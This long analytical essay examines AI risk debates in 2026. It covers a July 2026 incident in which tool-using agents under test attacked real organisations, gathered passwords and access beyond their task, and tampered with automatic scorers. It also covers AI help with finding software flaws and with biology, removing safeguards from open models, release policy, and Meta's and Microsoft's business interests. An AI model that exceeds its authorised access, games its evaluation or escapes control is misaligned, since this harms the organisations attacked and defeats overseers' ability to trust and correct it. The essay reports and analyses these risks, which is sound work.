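These events show that language models with tools can do harm that nobody asked for, and that companies can fail to notice for days. The attackers stole code and data but nobody died, so the events do not show that AI will cause human extinction. Any hacker could deliberately use the same abilities, which is a serious danger even if the models stay under human control.

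The agents in the Hugging Face attack also showed little wish to survive, unlike the AIs in many takeover stories. Greenblatt writes that agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers, which deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. LeCun can fairly cite this as evidence that intelligence does not come with a survival instinct. The agents also seldom seemed to want to deceive people, and aimed most of their tampering at the automatic scorer.

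Stuart Russell's argument does not depend on such an instinct. OpenAI's agents gathered passwords and access because these might help them pass a test, which is part of what instrumental convergence predicts. It also predicts that agents with longer-lasting goals would resist being switched off, but these agents had little reason to resist because their work ended with a single test.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. That is a personal judgment, but similar incidents are common enough to justify taking it seriously. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

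The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into a computer to do it. Claude helped prove the hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance and did nothing of the kind. This is mildly reassuring about people's ability to direct a very capable model, but it is weak evidence about a model that works for months without guidance.

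No safe experiment could settle whether AI might cause extinction, but some results would make it seem more or less likely. There would be much more reason to worry if an agent copied itself to outside computers without being told to, and kept running after its task was over and people had tried to stop it. It would be reassuring if capable agents repeatedly passed up realistic chances to escape, including when escaping would have helped them finish their work. Researchers would first have to make sure that the agents did not know they were being tested, and the dispute over the newer Claude models suggests that researchers cannot yet do this reliably.

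## Evidence on whether wide release makes powerful AI safer

The models that attacked real organisations in July 2026 were closed and running in tests. Mark Zuckerberg expects defenders to gain more than attackers once everyone has models like these. So far, the evidence gives his claim some support in cybersecurity, where a defender can copy a repair to a million machines at almost no cost, but much less in biology.

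### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 publicly disclosed software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% by the second half of 2026. Where the researchers could date the faulty code, serious flaws at least ten years old were found 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Few records identify the tool used to find a flaw, so nobody knows how much of this is due to AI, but the timing is consistent with AI playing a part.

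Repairs have not sped up to match. In one long-running programme that reports flaws to software makers, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Three companies that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before, but outside maintainers, often volunteers, fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that people sent them in bulk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to send its findings more slowly.

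*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models flaw reports as a queue. Suppose a project can fix 20 flaws a month and used to receive 15 reports. If AI raises reports to 50 a month, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. An attacker with a similar AI model could find many of the same flaws, so faster discovery helps only if repair keeps up.

Attackers do not seem to have sped up either. Among flaws that the US government lists as under attack within 90 days of disclosure, the typical delay before listing has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. The first explanation would support Zuckerberg's claim, while the second would mean it is still untested.

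The best evidence that AI can favour defenders comes from a restricted release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at finding software flaws than any public model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when the software's maker disclosed it fell by about 70%.

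Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers used, so this result doesn't show that attacks fell. Suppose that attackers exploit 14 of the 1,000 flaws a group of firms discloses. If the firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share exploited falls by 60%. The extra discoveries are still valuable, because attackers might have found some of those flaws later. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

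These defenders had a model that attackers lacked. The result supports giving defenders a head start, which Zuckerberg wants for the government, but it provides little evidence about the effects of giving everyone the same model at once.

### What Hugging Face used an open model for

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the break-in, the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after the break-in, but the disclosure does not credit the model with any of the repairs.

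The example still supports his argument. Hugging Face had first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Using its own copy of GLM-5.2 also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. Willison thinks the incident is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers can solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic has begun to do. But a small company that discovers a break-in at the weekend may not have approval, and it could use an open model without any.

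### Systems that nobody updates

Zuckerberg expects widely available AI to harden and update every system. But an old hospital scanner or factory controller may run software its maker stopped supporting years ago. Even where a fix exists, somebody has to install it, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

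Publishing a fix can make systems that haven't installed it less safe, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Mythos Preview turned public fixes into working attacks on web browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, an open model released in August, built attacks on six versions of Firefox using only information that was public when each version came out.

Automatic updates shorten the time that machines stay vulnerable. In one study, they repaired half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days when people had to install the update themselves. If repairs continued at the same rate, about 10% of the machines with automatic updates and 22% of the others would still be vulnerable after 90 days. A machine that gets no updates would stay vulnerable until somebody replaced or disconnected it.

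Zuckerberg's long-term answer is code that people can prove to be secure. Good evidence supports a simpler version of this, writing new code in languages that rule out common memory errors. Such errors made up 76% of the flaws in Google's Android system in 2019 but less than 20% in 2025. Rewriting old code is harder, and AI has so far translated only fairly small programs into one of these safer languages. Better code also wouldn't protect machines that never receive it.

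### What AI adds in a biology laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result does not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in an experiment. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

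Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are reassuring about 2025 models, but the reasons participants failed are less so. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. They found that many of the 56 people in the AI group who requested the right DNA had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had compared the 12 with all 56, which suggested that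 participants lacked practical skill. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

AI helps beginners more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials. Two from 2024 found no significant improvement from using AI, but a later one found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's results about 2.5-fold.

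Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes to it need only basic laboratory skills.

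### Why a vaccine takes longer than a software fix

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. In the months between, researchers had to give the vaccine to volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond and see who became ill, while factories prepared to make enough doses. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already the quickest step.

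If infections doubled every week during the wait and nobody slowed the spread, one case would become about 20,000 in 100 days and a million in 20 weeks. Faster regulatory approval of treatments, which Zuckerberg proposes, would help a great deal, and so would measures that need no new drug, such as better ventilation.

Zuckerberg prefers controls on physical materials, which would also help, though some dangerous designs got past even the improved DNA screening that Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested. Governments can use these controls and also ask developers to restrict help with dangerous tasks. If each measure independently stopped 90% of attempts, the two together would stop 99%.

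Zuckerberg proposes waiting for harmful examples before changing strategy, which would fail if the first example were a pandemic. A few years without such a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of one were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of three years passing without one.

Near misses could give an earlier warning, but only if somebody sees them. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases, found by Anthropic, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. A developer would probably never learn of such cases if people ran its model on their own computers, so a company that plans to wait for harmful examples has a particular reason to keep its strongest biology models closed.

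### What one more open model adds

The marginal risk of a model is the extra chance of harm from releasing it, compared with what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = P(harm if released) − P(harm if withheld)

Suppose a new open model would give an attacker a 2.1% chance of success. If the attacker can already download a model that gives a 2% chance, the release adds only 0.1 percentage points. If the best model already available gives 0.5%, the release adds 1.6 points.

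Beam, a Western open model announced on 16 October 2026, probably gave hackers little new help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already download, on four tests of software skills. Beam scored lower on all four, including one where it scored 43% and Kimi K3 scored 68%. But a model that is weak at coding can still be strong at biology, so developers need to make this comparison separately for each danger.

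*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing the most dangerous version somebody could make from the released weights, since an attacker would use that version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) regards trials with people as the direct way to measure marginal uplift, but warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt.

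If ten releases each raised the danger by 10%, together they would multiply it by about 2.6, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little. Meta's current framework would count the whole increase because its baseline is a world without general-purpose AI.

### How long defenders have

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ, partly because they measure different things. Lbath and colleagues report most of these:

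| Comparison | Open models' delay |
|---|---|
| Release of GLM 5.3, after partners got Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on 12 security tests | About 8 months |
| First documented expert-level search for flaws in real software, without human help | About 14 months |

The last figure is an upper bound, because people may have used open models this way before anyone documented it. The first figure is the most worrying. In a test of browser flaws, GLM 5.3 produced complete attacks in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 14%. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the overall gap at under a year and found that it had shortened.

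Software makers often take about four months to fix a flaw. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day its developer first shares the model with defenders. With a four-month gap between closed and open models, an open model with similar skills may be available by the time the fix is ready, before most users have installed it. With an eight-month gap, users would have several months to install the fix.

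### How well safeguards last

Users can retrain an open model to drop its refusals. Even a model that resists long retraining may hold out for only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars to the attacker, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone can build resistance strong enough to matter. The paper identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it as an attacker might.

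Leaving dangerous subjects out of the original training data seems to work better, because the model has less knowledge to recover. But this may also make it less useful to scientists, and someone who already has the missing information could give it to the model. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that retraining can also remove safeguards from closed models when their developers sell retraining as a service. This is a fair criticism of careless developers, but a developer can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the retrained model and close the customer's account.

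### The case for openness

Secrecy makes it hard to check what AI companies say. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws found in the project had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Outsiders can check an open model, and research on making safeguards last depends on models that researchers are free to attack.

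Restricted access also lets a company decide who gets protection. Anthropic's first partners were large American organisations, and Mosk concludes that the restriction created a gap in software security between countries. Independent researchers, who had no access, moved much of their search to other firms' code. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI helps protect systems such as voting and public benefits from hackers. A town that runs its own election website is unlikely to get early access to a restricted model.

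People can download Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 whatever Meta does. If Meta released nothing, defenders who do not want to depend on Chinese models would have fewer alternatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the spread of open models as inevitable and calls for work on resilience to their risks.

This is a strong case for releasing models that are no more dangerous than those already available. For a model that would give attackers a new capability, the evidence favours giving it to defenders first and releasing the weights later, if at all. A delay of a few months is worthwhile if people use it to repair and update their systems. In biology, a few months is too short to prepare for a new pathogen, so the bar for release should be much higher.

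### Measurements that would decide the matter

For cybersecurity, researchers should track how many real machines remain vulnerable after a fix is released, and how many of those attackers break into, before and after each major open release, counting old systems separately. Investigators should also record which model an attacker used, because Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. If successful attacks fell after open releases, including attacks on neglected systems, Zuckerberg would have good evidence for his claim. If attacks rose while most machines were still waiting for fixes, defenders would need a longer head start.

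Safeguards need to be tested for how much time and money it takes to remove them. Independent teams could do this before a model is released and publish the results. If removing a safeguard costs no more than a dinner, the company should give that safeguard no weight when it assesses marginal risk.

In biology, the most useful measurement would be a larger version of the 2025 trial, with harmless tasks, current models and participants with some training. One group would use the internet, another the best open model already available, and a third the proposed new model with its safeguards removed. If 6.6% of one group succeeded, researchers would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate in another. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group, so their trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

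Governments could meanwhile rehearse their response to an unfamiliar but harmless virus and time each step from detecting it to delivering the first million doses of a vaccine. If that still took most of a year, a new model that doubled people's success in the laboratory trial would be too dangerous to release, no matter how much it helped people defend software.

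## How each stance fits its company's business

Mark Zuckerberg says that spreading AI widely makes it safer, and doing so also suits Meta, which relies on advertising. Microsoft's leaders say people must stay in control of AI, and Microsoft sells AI to customers who want to control it. These business interests help predict what each company will do next, but whether its leaders are right depends on the evidence about the technology.

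### Why cheap models suit Meta

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). A lab that depends on selling access to its models can lose a lot of business when somebody releases a good free one. Meta would lose little, because even if all its other revenue had come from selling model access, which it did not, halving the price would have reduced its total revenue by only about 1.2%.

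Better AI helps Meta sell advertising. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. It attributed part of these increases to AI but did not say how much. Businesses that took advice from its AI assistant raised their ad spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not. PPC Land reported that by early 2026, more than 8 million advertisers were using Meta's AI tools to make their ads.

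Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and petrol. AI models complement Meta's advertising, but they are OpenAI's and Anthropic's main product. Meta can therefore gain from making models cheap and common, while those two companies lose.

Meta also had less to lose by giving models away because, as Chan and Ortutay wrote in August, it had struggled to keep up with the leading labs. Few customers will pay top prices for a model that is not among the best. Meta's position is changing, since it began selling access in July 2026 and announced Muse Wonder as its "first frontier model" in October (Meta 2026).

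The cost of data centres gives Meta another reason to want billions of users. The company's capital investments were $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its free cash flow, the money left after such investments, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

Meta has said it may earn income from its agent, Muse, through shopping fees and subscriptions. People use Muse mostly for shopping, and their average purchase is over $200. If Meta took a 5% fee, or about $10 a purchase, and $140 billion of equipment lasted five years, the equipment would cost $28 billion a year. Recovering that from fees alone would take 2.8 billion purchases a year, which is 280 each for ten million users or about three each for a billion. Advertising will pay for much of the equipment, but it still makes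 far more financial sense for Meta to build an agent for everyone than for a few.

The same business could also give Meta a reason to depart from Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, which is helping each person achieve their own goals. PPC Land points out that his August essay never mentions advertising, and asks whose goals an agent will serve when it interacts with Meta's advertising system. If a pair of shoes costs $190 from a shop that pays Meta nothing and $200 from one that pays it a $10 fee, the user's agent should choose the first shop, but Meta would earn more if it chose the second.

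### What Zuckerberg asked Washington for

Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that the essay's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". The match is close, though most of the proposals also have a reasonable public case:

| Request | How it would help Meta | The public case |
|---|---|---|
| Protect distillation | Meta could train its models on the outputs of stronger ones | Small firms and universities could do the same |
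| Ease limits on training data | Meta would be better placed against writers and artists who are suing it | Foreign labs face fewer limits |
| Keep export controls on chips | Chinese rivals would have less computing power | Rival governments would too |
| Avoid delays to releases | Meta could reach customers sooner | Defenders would get new models sooner |
| Build power plants and data centres faster | Meta could expand sooner and might rent out computing power | America would have more capacity than its rivals |

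Two of these requests conflict. Export controls slow Chinese labs by denying them chips, but distillation helps those labs catch up with fewer chips. Chan and Ortutay reported that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Zuckerberg defends distillation as a general principle, although he could ask for a right limited to American labs.

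Distillation helps trailing labs and hurts leading ones. Meta says it has reached the frontier, so other companies now have more reason to distill its models. If Zuckerberg still defends distillation when rivals are training on Muse Wonder's outputs, that will be good evidence that he means it.

Some of the essay's positions fit Meta's interests badly. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models, although a ban would remove the Chinese models that are Meta's strongest competitors in that market. His promise to give Meta's independent directors a say over releases could also delay Meta's own products. Meta would probably benefit from using the best Chinese models itself, so opposing a ban is not purely a sacrifice, but a company that cared only about beating its rivals would have asked for one.

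### State elections and the European code

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit on elections, to support candidates friendly to AI. Platformer describes their purpose as fighting state AI regulation and helping lawmakers who would allow new data centres. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and a group focused on California received $20 million, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The groups backed both Democrats and Republicans, especially in states considering AI laws or a halt to building data centres. The California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

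In July and August 2026 the groups returned $25 million to Meta, leaving $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that other AI super PACs had also cut back as voters grew angry about data centres and jobs, so Meta may have decided that its support was hurting candidates.

The original $65 million was a very large sum for state politics but equals only about four hours of Meta's capital spending in 2026. Meta could justify it commercially if it got even one large data centre running a few days earlier. The spending still matters for catastrophic risk because a candidate whom Meta supports for the sake of a data centre will also vote on safety rules, and California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models while Congress has not.

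Meta gave its reasons more fully in Europe. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that it would not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his post: "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. According to Kroet (2025) in Euronews, Meta had already complained that the EU's work on these rules stifled innovation.

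Those objections could be right, and refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the AI Act itself. But the code would also have been awkward for Meta's business. Developers who sign it agree to respect copyright holders' decisions to opt out of AI training, and to assess and limit the risks of their most powerful models, which is harder once anyone can download and alter them. Meta did sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, five days before the related legal duties took effect, according to PPC Land.

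Microsoft was friendlier than Meta to the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign and that it welcomed the EU's direct engagement with industry, according to remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft later signed. It sells software to European governments and to companies that must obey European law, so a reputation for cooperating with regulators matters more to Microsoft than to Meta.

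### Why Microsoft talks about control

If a bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and 99.9% go well, the bank still has ten serious mistakes to deal with every day. Microsoft's business customers therefore want agents they can restrict, monitor and switch off. Suleyman promises AI that stays subordinate to people, which fits what these customers want to buy.

This demand gives Microsoft more financial reason to work on some kinds of safety than others. Customers will pay to control the AI agents in their offices, but few will pay Microsoft to contain an experimental model in its lab. Microsoft's safety framework has a similar gap, since it sets no threshold for loss of control.

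Satya Nadella's emphasis on economic growth suits the company too. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out computing power and offers customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. It earns money when businesses use more AI, whichever firm made the model. Judging AI by growth draws attention to how widely people use it rather than to who has the best model. That was convenient in early 2025, when Microsoft had no leading model of its own.

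Microsoft also has a financial stake in its competitors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Three weeks later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure.

With these investments, Microsoft can profit even if its own models fail. But it depends on suppliers who also compete with it, which gives it a good reason to build its own models. Suleyman launched his superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after Microsoft's new contract with OpenAI allowed it. He has said competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*.

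Microsoft was entering the field late and needed a way to stand out. "Humanist superintelligence" drew on its existing reputation for care among businesses. Axios noted that Microsoft's approach might prove costlier or less efficient than one with fewer safeguards, and Suleyman acknowledged that this tension was difficult to manage.

Microsoft has given up little so far by taking this stance. In November 2025 Suleyman expected his team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. A month later he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control, but it had no such system at the time. It will be much easier to judge his intentions once Microsoft has spent tens of billions of dollars on a model and has to decide whether to abandon it.

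### Criticising Anthropic while owning part of it

Suleyman called Claude, Anthropic's flagship product, dangerous when he attacked the company's treatment of it. That is unusual for an investor, but Microsoft is also Anthropic's customer, and Suleyman wants to replace Claude with Microsoft's own models.

Microsoft would probably gain more by replacing Claude than it would lose as an Anthropic shareholder. Suppose it owned 2% of Anthropic and paid it $1 billion a year for Claude. If Microsoft could do the same work with its own model for $600 million, it would save $400 million, while its share of Anthropic's lost revenue would be at most $20 million. Anthropic would also have spent some of the $1 billion on Azure computing, which reduces the saving, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. The investment therefore gives Suleyman little reason to stay quiet.

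His view that AI is never a person also has a commercial advantage. If customers believed that models could suffer, they might hesitate to overwork or delete them. But Anthropic depends far more on selling Claude's work than Microsoft does, and it still takes the possibility that models suffer seriously. This may earn Anthropic some goodwill, but if companies simply believed whatever helped them sell AI, we would expect Anthropic to dismiss the possibility.

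### When stances changed and when they did not

If interests were driving these opinions, the opinions should have moved when the interests did. Some of them have:

| Speaker | Stance | Interests | Did they move together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Dismissed the danger from 2019 to 2026 | Meta came to rely on language models, then he founded a rival to them | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Defended open release in 2024, kept the best models closed in 2026 | Meta caught up with other labs and began selling access | Largely |
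| Mustafa Suleyman | Called existential risk a distraction in 2023 and control an urgent challenge in 2025 | Began building superintelligence for Microsoft in 2025 | Partly |
| Satya Nadella | Dismissed AGI milestones in 2025, called himself "AGI-pilled" in 2026 | A declaration of AGI stopped being a threat to Microsoft's income | Partly |
| Alexandr Wang | Warned of loss of control in 2025 and 2026 | Took charge of Meta's AI between the two warnings | No |

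LeCun's view is the clearest case of one that business interests cannot explain. He argued against fears of an AI takeover in 2019, more than three years before Meta released its first Llama model and needed a safety argument for sharing it. He was never a neutral observer, because he worked for a company that used AI heavily. But he also called language models a dead end while Meta was spending billions on them.

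Zuckerberg's position on open release has followed Meta's interests most closely. He became more cautious in July 2025, soon after Meta bought 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI, and hired Wang to build superintelligence. By the time Meta had a model it considered equal to the best, it had a service for selling access and was withholding that model's weights. The timing does not prove that his motive was financial, because growing danger would also have justified more caution.

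Nadella's case is harder to judge. He dismissed claims of AGI while the OpenAI contract made them a threat to Microsoft, and was more willing to use the term once it no longer did. Yet he was still using economic growth as his test in June 2026, two months after the AGI clause ended. AI had also improved a great deal in the meantime, which alone is a reason to take AGI more seriously.

Suleyman had been writing about containment before he joined Microsoft, so his job did not create that concern. But by the month he announced that he would build a superintelligence, he was speaking more urgently about controlling it. He may have learned more about the danger, or he may have wanted to assure people that his new team would be careful.

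Wang's warning in November 2026 does little for Meta. It fits poorly with Zuckerberg's complaint about talk of doom, and it gives politicians a reason to restrict the work Wang runs. Meta could benefit somewhat from his proposal that labs devote most of their computing power to people, because it already plans to serve billions of them. The warning might also attract researchers who care about safety. But Wang could have secured those benefits for Meta without doubting that humanity could control a far more capable superintelligence. He had also written about losing control before he worked for Meta.

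A company's interests can also affect which opinions the public hears without changing what its leaders believe, so LeCun and Suleyman could both be sincere and still be useful to their employers. Meta had good reason to welcome LeCun's frequent interviews arguing that fears of AI were exaggerated, and Microsoft hired Suleyman after he had written a book on containment.

### How much a convenient opinion is worth

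It is too easy to explain a stance by self-interest after the fact. Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown in September 2026 seems to fit the interests of a company that had just spent heavily on data centres. But if Meta was six months behind at the time, it could have caught up during a government pause that covered only models stronger than the best existing ones. Critics could then have explained support for a slowdown by self-interest too.

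A better approach is to ask how likely a leader would be to say something if it were false. In terms of odds, the effect of a statement on a listener's beliefs should be

odds afterwards = odds before × P(says it if true) / P(says it if false)

An inconvenient statement usually deserves more weight than a convenient one, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose Zuckerberg would defend open release 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. His defence should then raise a listener's estimate that it is safe from 50% to only about 51%. Suppose someone in Wang's position would warn about loss of control 20% of the time if the danger were serious and 5% of the time if it were not. His warning should then raise a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 50% to 80%, though Wang could have motives that nobody has noticed.

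A company's commercial interests are a reason for caution only when readers are taking its leader's word for something. People can check Zuckerberg's arguments without trusting him. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its break-in, and that is evidence for open release no matter how much Meta earns from advertising. Microsoft would profit from selling better controls on agents, but those controls would also have prevented several of the attacks in July 2026.

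Leaders who warn of catastrophe also have business interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so strict rules on open models could remove cheap competitors. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. PPC Land reported that an open letter from 77 firms, including Meta, led to accusations in July 2026 that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned, though people disputed whether this described its position fairly.

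Anthropic spends money on politics too, including $20 million given to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the connected network of super PACs. That network supports tighter rules than its larger rival, Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of OpenAI's investors funded Leading the Future. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on the most powerful AI models.

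OpenAI's leaders have taken different positions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, while Brockman had helped to fund the campaign for lighter regulation. By October, Brockman had reportedly cancelled a further $25 million donation to that campaign.
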